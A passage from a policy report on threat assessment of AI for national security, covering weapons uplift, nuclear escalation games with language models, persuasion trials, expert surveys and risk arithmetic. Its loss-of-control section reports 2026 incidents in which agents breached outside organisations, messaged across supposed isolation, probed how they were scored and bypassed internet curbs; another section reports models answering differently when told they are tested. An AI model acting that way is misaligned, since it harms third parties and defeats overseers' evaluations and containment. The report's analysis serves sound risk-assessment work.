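where r is the time needed with AI divided by the time needed without it, and σ measures how much engineers differ (it is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of their times). If σ is 0.5, which means that engineers' times typically differ from the middle value by a factor of up to about 1.6, a trial needs about 9 people per group to detect a halving of the time. It needs about 52 to detect a cut of a quarter. A weapons laboratory could manage either.

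Such a trial measures s for tasks that last days. Assessors can estimate p from the schedules of past programmes, which show how many months a project spent on design and how many it spent waiting for parts, money or a test range. Records from teams that have adopted AI are harder to interpret, since programmes run late for many reasons and the best-run teams may adopt it first. Introducing AI to similar teams at different times, in random order, would allow a fairer comparison between teams with and without it.

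Neither method would show whether AI can find a kind of weapon that nobody has thought of. Generous and colleagues want the national laboratories to search for such weapons with very large numbers of AI agents, because they see no other way to find out. This may be the only direct test, but it is also weapons research, and a rival that learned of it could reasonably start its own search.

Testing an unreleased American model mainly shows what it could do for American programmes, or for a state that stole it. To learn about China, the US government has to test the models that Chinese engineers actually use, and Remler proposes a classified programme at the national laboratories to do that. Because a major rival has its own models, military research uplift is a weak reason to delay the release of a commercial model. It is better suited to intelligence assessments, which defence planners use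 to judge how soon they may face a new weapon. Work on p for these assessments could start immediately, because it requires only old schedules and someone with permission to read them.

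## Escalation, influence operations and loss of control

An assessment built around weapons and the people who might use them will probably miss three risks: two states can end up in a war that neither wanted, a foreign government can try to change how another country's voters think, and an AI agent can break into a computer system that nobody told it to attack. In the first case, neither state has decided to attack at the outset, and in the third, no human intends harm.

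### How AI could worsen a crisis

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. The most dangerous kind is the move from conventional to nuclear weapons. AI could make escalation more likely by leaving leaders less time to decide, giving them false information about an attack, or making a state fear that an enemy's first strike could destroy its nuclear weapons.

The security experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed warned that AI could leave less time for decisions and make war politically easier. In a nuclear crisis, people need time to find out whether an alarm is false. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, and a warning system raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. An alarm then has about a 1% chance of being real. If AI halved the number of false alarms, that chance would still be only about 2%. A more accurate system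 could therefore make a country less safe if its leaders trusted it enough to stop checking its alarms.

According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states (all except Israel and North Korea) have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls this principle necessary but insufficient, since states have not agreed on what it means or how to hold each other to it. A president could make the final decision alone and still rely on an AI system's account of what the radars had detected. An essay in *Foreign Affairs* therefore argues that humans should also control early warning, partly because AI models can present something false as fact (hallucination) and enemies can feed them misleading data (spoofing).

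### Could AI find every submarine?

Nuclear deterrence depends on a state's ability to retaliate after an attack. States protect that ability by hiding some of their weapons, mostly on submarines and mobile launchers. AI could help a rival find these weapons by picking out faint signals and combining data from many sensors.

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, wrote an essay on whether AI will end mutual assured destruction. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, they said that a state with AI that undermined deterrence could gain an unrivalled ability to threaten and dominate its adversaries. But they think AI probably won't end deterrence (80,000 Hours, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, 2026).

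The main reason to agree with them is that a disarming strike has to be nearly perfect. Suppose a state has ten submarines at sea, and a rival has a 90% chance of finding and sinking each one, independently of the others. The rival's chance of sinking all ten is about 35%, and one surviving submarine could destroy several cities. To be 99% sure of sinking all ten, the rival would need a 99.9% chance against each.

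Mobile missiles pose a different problem because they can move after a rival has spotted them. A launcher travelling at 40 km an hour could be 20 km away by the time a missile with a 30-minute flight arrived. The attacker would need to track every launcher continuously while also hunting the submarines. Fearon argues that the attacker could also never test the whole plan in advance.

However, the submarine calculation assumes that each submarine's chance of escape is independent of the others'. A new way of sensing could expose all of them at once, and then ten submarines would be little safer than one. A sudden advance in undersea sensing, like the one Pruet and colleagues imagine, is therefore more dangerous than steady improvement. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike feasible. Such a strike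 could start and end a great-power war within hours. The argument may hold for a very large lead, but a modest one would probably leave the defender time to add decoys, change patrol routes or build more launchers.

A state might also act dangerously because it wrongly believes that it is vulnerable. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes that beliefs about technological progress, as well as the progress itself, affect the risks countries will take in using AI in the nuclear domain. For example, a government that feared an enemy could find its submarines might prepare to launch its missiles as soon as it received warning of an attack, before any enemy missiles had landed. This would make an accidental war more likely even if nobody could find the submarines.

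### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Nobody has observed how AI advice affects a real nuclear crisis, so researchers have put language models in charge of simulated ones. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the early Cold War superpowers. The models played 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They moved simultaneously, and their actions did not have to match their announcements.

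Each model made 14 appearances, counting both sides when it played itself. The table gives the number of appearances in which it reached each level.

| Model | Limited nuclear use or higher | Threat of a strategic strike or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

At least one player reached the level of limited nuclear use in 95% of games. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when losing.

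GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models, mostly by holding back, but won six of its eight games with a deadline, in which it escalated much further. Testing it only without a deadline would have made it look cautious. But the deadline games also used different scenarios, including one in which players were told that failing to strike first meant certain destruction, so the deadline may not have been the only cause.

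Some of the most alarming results are less clear than they look. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of nuclear action both times, and a random "accident" Payne had built into the game raised it to the maximum. The scale also places two kinds of nuclear threat above limited nuclear use, so the 95% may include games where a player only made threats.

The game's rules are a bigger problem because they rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The models did not see the numerical scale, but they saw the result of every turn. Several scenarios also included warnings that backing down would bring disaster. Refusing to concede may therefore have been a good strategy in the game, so it is weak evidence that the models would advise a real government never to compromise.

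### Different tests, different answers

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and Scale AI, found far less nuclear use. Their 151 scenarios cover four areas of nuclear policy, and 76 concern escalation. They varied the wording and the country the model was advising, and asked eight models each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, but nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

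The 2% and 95% figures differ partly because the first is a share of answers and the second is a share of games. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision independently had a 2% chance of being nuclear use, almost half of the games would include it. The rules and scenarios probably explain much of the remaining difference, though the studies also used mostly different models.

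The answers also varied between runs. They matched across all five runs on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. This difference may partly reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* also cites the main result of *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

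Telling a model that it is being tested also makes a large difference. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked 20 models to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing they would be to start a full-scale war against another country. The study varied five facts about the war, such as its chance of success and whether civilian casualties would be high. The average answer was 20.7. Adding one sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values lowered the average to 7.3, and every model became less willing.

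The sentence also changed which facts most affected the models' answers. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect for 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12, mainly because the models gave less weight to success. The weight they gave to civilian casualties did not clearly increase overall. A ministry that announced the purpose of its test might therefore approve a model that would give quite different advice in ordinary use.

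### Why a game says little about a government

These experiments measure what a model chooses when nobody can overrule it. In a real crisis, a leader hears from generals, diplomats and allies, and has reason to fear dying in the war. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave people the same choices, so their results don't show whether the models are more aggressive than human leaders. In an earlier study, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive.

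A better experiment would put human teams in the same crisis, give half of them an AI adviser, and compare how quickly and how far each group escalated. The adviser should be the system a ministry plans to buy, configured as the ministry would use it, since its instructions and data could change the advice.

Escalation belongs in a national security assessment because even a small increase in the chance of nuclear war would matter enormously. But testing a commercial model before release would reveal little about escalation risk. Assessors mainly need to know where governments have put AI in warning and command systems, how much time leaders would have to decide, and how well rivals can find each other's forces. Defence and intelligence agencies are most likely to have that information.

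### How persuasive AI is in a trial

An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort to change what people in another country believe or do. Governments ran them long before AI, but needed people to write the messages and answer replies. AI removes most of that labour and may also be more persuasive than people are.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published June 2026) provides the best evidence on that. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, talked to an AI system or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. They were not told whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

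Compared with the control group, ordinary people moved opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite debaters by 8.3 and AI by about 13. The debaters had chosen the issues and been paid to research them for about eight hours. Coaching some of the debaters with the AI system that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to roughly human length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation also predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, so someone running an influence operation would lose little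 by letting the AI make things up.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised donations by 21 pence per person compared with the control group, and professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence. This is evidence that AI can change behaviour as well as opinions, though participants gave up little by donating part of a small bonus.

When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Neither the human persuaders' effect nor any effect on donations was still detectable.

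### From a trial to an effect on a state

In the trial, researchers paid people to have a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. But a foreign government has to find people to target, hold their attention and get past the platform's checks. The average change in a country's opinion is roughly the share of people reached multiplied by the average change among them. If an operation reached 1% of adults and was as persuasive as the trial, the shift in national opinion would be 0.13 points at first and 0.02 points several months later.

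To move national opinion by one point on polling day, the operation would have to hold such conversations with about 8% of adults just before the vote, or with more than half several months earlier. A one-point change in average attitude is also not the same as a one-percentage-point change in vote share. A rival campaign could use the same models to argue back, and people might trust a stranger less than they trust their friends.

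These obstacles are weaker in some cases. A close election might depend on a few thousand voters in one region. An operation could talk to them repeatedly, although nobody has tested whether repetition makes the effect last. It could also target a few officials or soldiers instead of the public, but the trial's results may not apply to them, since they could be more suspicious of strangers.

A popular chatbot would largely avoid the problem of reaching people because its users start the conversations. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots each week, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a developer could influence public debates by choosing which positions its models argue for. A government with power over such a company might therefore have more influence than one running thousands of fake accounts.

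Influence operations belong in a national security assessment if they are defined only as covert or deceptive action by foreign states and their proxies. A broader definition would encourage security agencies to monitor ordinary political argument, which could damage a democracy more than the operations themselves. The trial is strong evidence that AI can persuade people in conversation, but it doesn't measure how often an operation could draw people into a conversation. An assessor could learn more about that from social media companies than from another persuasion test.

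### When AI agents went outside their limits

Hackenburg and colleagues also mention that an AI system with goals of its own could use persuasion on its auditors. That could contribute to a loss of control, in which people have no clear way to regain control of the system. Nothing that severe has happened, but in 2026 agents from several developers reached systems they had no permission to enter.

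The best-documented case began on 11 July, when OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scoring them.

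Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer. Developers' agents also reached an Australian government portal.

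In September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

These incidents are good evidence that developers can't yet rely on their agents to respect limits, or on their own barriers to contain them. They can fairly be called ordinary engineering failures, because the developers had told some of the agents to practise hacking and had not contained them properly. That explanation also gives reason to doubt that the agents wanted power or would have resisted being switched off. OpenAI moved to contain its agents once it had identified them.

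### Harm without an adversary

Intelligence agencies usually detect a threat by finding signs of intent. They might intercept a conversation about an attack, notice an unusual purchase or recruit someone inside the group. These methods would not have worked in the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI's staff intended to run a test, and even reading every message between them would have revealed no plot.

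The warning signs were in the agents' messages and actions, which OpenAI was in the best position to monitor, but it was slow to recognise them. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company did not find that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the attack public.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes how risks of this kind blur the usual distinction between threat and vulnerability. In most attacks, an enemy exploits a weakness, but with a powerful AI system, weak oversight could itself create the threat. An assessor who looked for hostile groups first and weaknesses second would find no hostile group to list.

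When there is no attacker, the likelihood of an incident can't be estimated from intent. One option is to estimate the number of incidents by multiplying the rate at which agents exceed their limits by the number of tasks they carry out. If an agent did so once in 100,000 tasks, and a developer ran ten million tasks a year, there would be about 100 incidents a year. If the rate halved but the number of tasks doubled, there would still be about 100. The rate may also change with each new model, and agents that share information could fail together, as hundreds did in July.

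A government can't deter an AI agent by threatening prison or retaliation, but it can give the developer reasons to be careful, for example by making it liable for damage or requiring it to report incidents quickly.

Loss of control belongs in a national security assessment even for people who doubt the most extreme scenarios. A break-in at a power company or a ministry could do the same damage whether a spy or a badly contained AI agent caused it, and the victim might not be able to tell which it was. If an American company's AI agents entered a Chinese or Russian military network, officials there could reasonably suspect the US government, which might not know what had happened until the company told it.

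## Comparing and combining risks of different kinds

A government that accepts all of these risks as matters of national security still has to divide limited money and staff among them. Actual harm from hacking is better documented, but a biological attack could kill far more people. One way to compare them is to calculate each risk as chance times consequence and see how much AI adds to it.

### An invented comparison

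The figures in this example are invented, except for the multipliers for biology, which come from the 2025 laboratory trial.

Suppose the chance of a serious cyberattack is 10% a year and the attack would cause a loss of 1 unit, so the expected loss is 0.1 units a year. If AI triples the chance, the expected loss rises by 0.2 units a year. Suppose also that the chance of a major biological attack is 0.1% a year and the attack would cause a loss of 1,000 units, so the expected loss is 1 unit a year. If AI multiplies that chance by 1.4, the expected loss rises by 0.4 units a year.

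| Risk | Chance without AI | Loss | AI multiplies the chance by | Change in expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 10% | 1 | 3 | +0.2 |
| Biology, low estimate | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.74 | −0.26 |
| Biology, central estimate | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.4 | +0.4 |
| Biology, high estimate | 0.1% | 1,000 | 2.62 | +1.62 |

On the central estimate, AI adds twice as much biological risk as cyber risk, although it has a much larger effect on the chance of a cyberattack. But the trial's 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62. At the low end, AI would make a biological attack less likely, perhaps because bad advice wastes attackers' time. At the high end, it would add about eight times as much biological risk as cyber risk.

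The two risks are equal when the multiplier for biology is 1.2. If the uncertainty in the trial's estimate roughly follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 70% chance that the true multiplier is higher. This would be a modest reason to put biology first, but only if the invented figures were right. If the chance of a biological attack without AI were 0.05% instead of 0.1%, the two risks would be equal at the trial's central estimate.

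Governments can't determine from experience which baseline is right. A yearly chance of 0.1% means about a 5% chance of at least one attack in 50 years, while 0.14% means about 7%. A government could therefore learn almost nothing from 50 years without an attack about whether AI had raised the risk. A tripling of serious cyberattacks, from one a decade to three, would be much easier to notice.

Even the multipliers from the trial are poor estimates of how much AI raises the chance of an attack, because they cover only success at a laboratory task. They leave out how many people would attempt an attack and whether those people could complete the other steps. If AI also led 50% more people to try, the multiplier would be 2.1 instead of 1.4. If the likely attackers were trained biologists who could do the laboratory work anyway, it might be close to 1.

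The calculation also treats one disaster of 1,000 units as no worse than a thousand separate attacks of 1 unit each. Most governments would probably consider the single disaster worse, since a country can recover from small attacks one at a time. This is a reason to give biological risks more weight than their expected loss alone would justify.

This kind of calculation is therefore more useful for finding which inputs matter than for producing a final ranking. Here, a better estimate of the baseline chance of a biological attack could change that ranking as easily as a better uplift trial could.

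### How long defences take

A yearly figure also leaves out how long a danger lasts before defenders catch up. Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that Mythos was, in some ways, easy to deal with, because companies might have needed only a few weeks' head start to patch their software. Vaccines, stockpiles of equipment and more resilient infrastructure take much longer to prepare.

Suppose defenders need one month to remove the added cyber risk in the example and three years to remove the added biological risk. AI would then add about 0.017 units of expected cyber loss and 1.2 units of expected biological loss in total. The added biological loss is about 70 times as large as the added cyber loss over the whole period, though only twice as large per year.

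That probably exaggerates the difference, because a patch protects only the organisations that install it. The Federation of American Scientists notes that many critical systems remain poorly protected even as attack tools spread. If it took a year for enough organisations to install the patches, the cyber total would be 0.2 units and the ratio would fall to six. New models may also keep finding new flaws.

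Long lead times also affect when a government has to decide. It can wait for good evidence of a new hacking ability and still have time to respond. If it waits for equally good evidence about biology, it may face three years without adequate defences. Starting early risks wasting money, but less so for disease surveillance and protective equipment, which also help against natural outbreaks.

### Steps that nobody can undo

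Publishing a model's weights is irreversible. Leicht and Phillips-Robins make the same point about exporting advanced chips, which the US government can't retrieve once they leave the country.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new model adds 1 unit of expected loss a year. If the model is closed and its developer withdraws it after three months, the expected loss from releasing it is 0.0125 units. If its weights are public and the danger lasts ten years, the expected loss is 0.5 units, which is 40 times as much because the danger lasts 40 times as long.

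The real gap could be smaller. A developer might fail to notice the danger or be reluctant to withdraw a profitable product. The danger from an open-weight model might fade as defences improve, or a rival might soon publish something similar anyway. Withholding weights also prevents researchers and defenders from using them. But a developer can reverse that decision later, which isn't possible after publishing the weights.

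This justifies asking for stronger evidence of safety before an open release than before a closed one, but not banning open models altogether. Leicht and Phillips-Robins fear that a ban could become the default because officials may find it almost impossible to clear an open model, whose safeguards attackers can remove. They want the government to develop evaluations that assume those safeguards will fail, so that officials have an alternative to a ban.

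### When risks affect one another

The example treats cyber and biology as separate, but one event can affect both. In *Converging Risks*, the Federation of American Scientists warns that its formula of threat times vulnerability times consequence is a rule of thumb. The three terms influence one another, for instance when attackers adapt to new defences. AI can also increase all three at once, and a 20% rise in each would raise the total risk by 73%.

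The theft of a model's weights can raise several risks at once. Suppose a thief takes a model that is good at hacking, biology and missile guidance, and that this adds 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1 units of expected loss in those fields. Preventing the theft would avoid 0.7 units of expected loss. If the government treated the theft only as a cybersecurity problem, it might count just the 0.2 units and spend too little on protecting the weights. Publishing the weights could raise the same risks, and would give far more people access to the model.

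Releasing a single powerful model can also raise every risk at once, even if its weights stay private. Suppose a government allows a model to add up to 0.5 units of risk in each of five fields. A model that added 0.4 units in every field would pass all five tests while adding 2 units overall. Officials therefore need to assess the total added risk as well as the risk in each field.

A common cause also makes disasters more likely to coincide. If two disasters each have a 10% chance of happening in a given year and are independent, both will happen in only 1% of years. If the same cause always triggers both, they will coincide in 10% of years. The expected number of disasters is the same, but emergency services would have to deal with both at once ten times as often.

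A cyberattack can also make another disaster worse by disabling the systems that detect or respond to it. The Federation uses the 2017 NotPetya malware, which did not involve AI, as an example of damage spreading far beyond the original target. NotPetya disrupted production at the drug company Merck, which had to borrow vaccine doses from a US government stockpile. The same disruption during an epidemic could have cost lives.

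Suppose a biological attack causes a loss of 1,000 units if hospitals and laboratories are working, but 3,000 if a cyberattack has disabled them. If a cyberattack has disabled them in one biological attack out of ten, the average loss is 1,200 units. If AI raises that share to three in ten, the average rises to 1,600. With a 0.1% yearly chance of a biological attack, the increase adds 0.4 units to the expected yearly loss, even if AI gives no help with biology. That is twice what AI added to the cyber risk in the original example, but an assessor who studied only cyber risk would miss it.

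Interference with detection can be harder to notice. The Federation describes how an attacker could corrupt the data used to train an early-warning system, causing errors that stay hidden until a crisis. The main danger from a break-in that seemed minor to a cybersecurity team could therefore be nuclear.

The Federation does not estimate how often risks would combine in these ways, and the figures here are only illustrations. People can imagine a connection between almost any two dangers, so assessors should look for specific links, such as a hospital network or a shared source of data, and estimate those.

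### A survey of national security practitioners

With so few reliable inputs, one option is to ask experts which risks matter most. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 people by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, funded both this survey and *Converging Risks*. The researchers invited 350 people through professional networks and collected answers between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of those who completed the survey, 87% worked or had worked for the US government.

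When respondents ranked the three greatest threats from AI to US national security, 72% included adversarial misuse and 51% included automated disinformation. Security flaws in AI systems and humans gradually handing over control to AI tied at 39%.

The 72% can't help a government choose between cyber and biology, because the survey gave "AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons" as examples of adversarial misuse. If the people who chose it had split evenly between separate options for the two, each would have received 36%, putting both below disinformation. (Some people might have chosen both, so the true figures could have been higher.)

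Smaller groups answered questions about particular fields. Of the 42 respondents on nuclear weapons, half thought the risks of putting current or near-term AI into nuclear command and control outweighed the benefits, while 21% viewed the idea positively. They most often ranked wrong or ambiguous AI recommendations and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, among their top three risks, with 62% choosing each. In their written answers, they worried more about accidental nuclear use than about a deliberate strike.

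Only 25 people answered the section on chemical and biological weapons. Of these, 52% thought AI favoured attackers, 12% thought it favoured defenders and 24% expected a rough balance. Most (64%) were very or extremely concerned that AI would worsen the problem of dual-use research in biology, compared with 41% for chemistry. About 70% thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of biological weapons development or would do so within three years. But respondents disagreed about how much AI's ability to design pathogens matters when growing, storing and spreading them are still difficult.

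The 52% is 13 of 25 people. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way, and this sample was not random. The two groups also answered different questions, one mainly about command systems and the other mainly about attackers. Their answers therefore don't show which danger practitioners consider greater.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably includes too many people who already think AI is an important policy issue. The survey's timing may also have affected the answers. It opened a few weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos and closed the day before Hugging Face disclosed that AI agents had broken into its systems, so practitioners might be more worried about uncontrolled agents if asked today.

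In the survey, about 34 of the 111 respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they consider acceptable. The foreword calls this a majority of respondents, but it is a majority (61%) only of the 56 people who gave usable answers to both questions. Of those asked about an acceptable level, 24% said they were too uncertain to name one.

The written answers are in some ways more useful than the percentages because assessors can investigate the specific ways respondents said one risk could lead to another. Several described weak cybersecurity as a route to stolen model weights, stolen weapons designs and loss of control.

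### The Delphi study

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked experts for probabilities as well as rankings. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study began with 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

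The experts estimated the severity only of the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each of the 24 risks. For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage to society on a comparable scale. The experts made one set of estimates assuming no new measures against AI risks and another assuming "pragmatic", cost-effective measures.

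| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Weapons and cyberattacks again form a single category, which includes hacking, autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A 21% chance over five years is about 4.6% a year if the risk is the same each year. An assessor can't use that figure as the chance of a biological attack, because a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would also count.

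The scale also equates money with lives at a questionable rate. If a $100 billion loss is as bad as a million deaths, each life is worth $100,000. US regulators generally value preventing a death at more than $10 million, which would make a million deaths more than 100 times as bad as the financial loss. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds for different harms may not be equivalent. Any comparison of unlike risks needs an exchange rate like this, and governments should state the one they use.

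Adding up the results would be another mistake. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If each of the 18 had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if they were independent, but 10% if they always happened together. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined probability, and they think the outcomes are probably correlated. Some categories also overlap. For example, a biological weapon made with AI could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

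The ranking of the risks is also fragile. The top five have average severity ratings between 3.44 and 3.49 on the study's five-point scale. For weapons and cyberattacks, the 95% interval around the 21% estimate is about 15% to 28%, which includes the central estimates for all the other risks in the table. The study provides fair evidence that its experts see these risks as serious, but almost no evidence that the first is worse than the fourth.

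The experts specialise in AI risk and don't have a tested record as forecasters. Saeri and colleagues point out that such specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than proven forecasters do, and that people worried about AI may be more likely to volunteer. The drop from 21% to 12% is weak evidence that any particular policy would work, because the study didn't define "pragmatic" measures and experts may have imagined different ones.

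### What expert rankings are good for

Expert rankings are most useful for deciding what to investigate. They can identify a danger officials have overlooked, and the reasons experts give may lead to something an assessor can check. The rankings can also reveal agreement on policy that doesn't depend on exact probabilities. In the practitioner survey, for example, 96% of respondents said humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

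A ranking doesn't show how far apart the risks are. An expert who thinks biological risk is slightly worse than cyber risk and one who thinks it is a hundred times worse would put them in the same order, but they might recommend very different budgets. Rankings also can't measure uplift, since an expert may rank biological risk first because of how bad a pandemic would be, even if AI has barely changed the chance of one.

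These two exercises are also not fully independent of each other. Tkeshelashvili is one of the Delphi study's many co-authors, a large number of whom took part as experts, and both groups of respondents were following much the same public debate about AI. Both exercises put weapons near the top, but both grouped biological weapons with hacking.

Experts could help more directly with the comparison if researchers asked them about each risk separately. A panel could estimate the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills a million people and of a cyberattack that costs $100 billion, each with and without AI. The panel could also forecast events over the next few months, and researchers could then give more weight to the members whose forecasts were right. A good record on short-term questions would be better evidence than a job title that someone can judge the chance of a one-in-a-thousand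 disaster, though it would not prove it.

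## What a complete threat assessment contains and who can carry it out

Expert panels and expected-loss calculations can only compare risks that someone has already listed. A government judging a new model also needs a procedure that sets out what to test, who should test it, and what to do when an unexpected danger turns up.

### What "complete" can mean

A threat assessment cannot include threats that nobody has thought of. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* mentions an AI agent that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. An official listing dangers in 2024 would probably have left out both incidents.

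An assessment can still be complete in a useful sense if assessors examine every known domain or openly exclude it with a reason, and if there is a way to add new domains. OpenAI, for example, publicly explained why it stopped tracking nuclear weapons as a risk, so a government can see the gap and fill it. If a report never mentions nuclear weapons, readers can't tell whether the assessors found no risk or didn't check.

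An agency could abuse this definition by excluding whatever is inconvenient, so the acceptable reasons for exclusion should be few and easy to check. They are that a short test found little ability, that another named body is doing the work, or that the model cannot affect the main bottleneck. Running out of time is an honest reason, but it leaves the assessment incomplete.

Adding new domains requires an official who is responsible for the list and must act on new findings. These can come from developers' reports of misuse and incidents, or from testers who are given a few days to explore the model without a script. The official would then decide, within about a month, whether an unexpected finding belongs in an existing domain or needs a new one.

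### Domains and actors

A complete assessment has ten parts, illustrated here with an invented example and made-up figures. Suppose an American company plans to sell Model X, a closed model, to manufacturers. The model is average at hacking, strong in chemistry and engineering, and able to work for days as an agent.

The first part is the list of domains.

| Domain | Decision for Model X | Reason |
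|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Short test | Scores below the executive order's threshold |
| Biological weapons | Short test | Only moderate ability |
| Chemical weapons | Full examination | Strong ability |
| Radiological weapons | Exclude | It can't supply a source, and its hacking is too weak to threaten a power plant |
| Nuclear weapons | Refer to the nuclear laboratories | Outsiders can't judge the answers |
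| Conventional weapons | Full examination | Strong at guidance software |
| Military research | Refer to defence planners | Rival states have their own models |
| Escalation | Exclude | No armed force plans to use it for warnings or advice |
| Influence operations | Short test | No more persuasive than models already on sale |
| Loss of control | Full examination | It will run unsupervised on customers' networks |

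A complete assessment need not cost ten times as much as a narrow one, because only three of the ten domains need long tests. The nuclear entry will remain incomplete until the laboratories report their results.

The second part covers actors and intent. The actors most likely to gain from Model X are a well-funded group that wants chemical weapons but has weak chemists, and an armed group that has a workshop but few programmers. Only intelligence agencies are likely to know whether such groups exist and what they want. Assessors who can't see that intelligence should report the chance that a group would succeed if it tried, and leave the number of attempts blank, because nobody could check a guess once it was included in the total.

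### Pathways, tests and existing means

In the third part, assessors divide each pathway into steps and find the bottleneck. Suppose the chemical group has a 30% chance of obtaining ingredients, a 40% chance of making a small amount, a 20% chance of producing enough, and a 25% chance of releasing it effectively. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. The group's overall chance of success is 0.6%, and its bottleneck is producing enough of the chemical.

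The fourth part is testing what the model can do with its safeguards removed. Testing can start with question sets such as DualChem, which take few resources to run. Chemists and engineers would then run uplift trials on harmless tasks that need similar skills.

An agent needs a different kind of test, one that examines its actions as well as its final result. Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that earlier methods checked only the result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, and could miss a huge mistake along the way. Model X might design an excellent pump after logging into a supplier's computer without permission to get the drawings, and testers would find the login only by reading the record of its actions.

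The fifth part compares the model with existing means. The table adds an open-weight model that anyone can already download.

| Step | No AI | Existing open-weight model | Model X without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain ingredients | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Make a small amount | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| Produce enough | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Release it effectively | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Overall | 0.6% | 1.35% | 2.1% |

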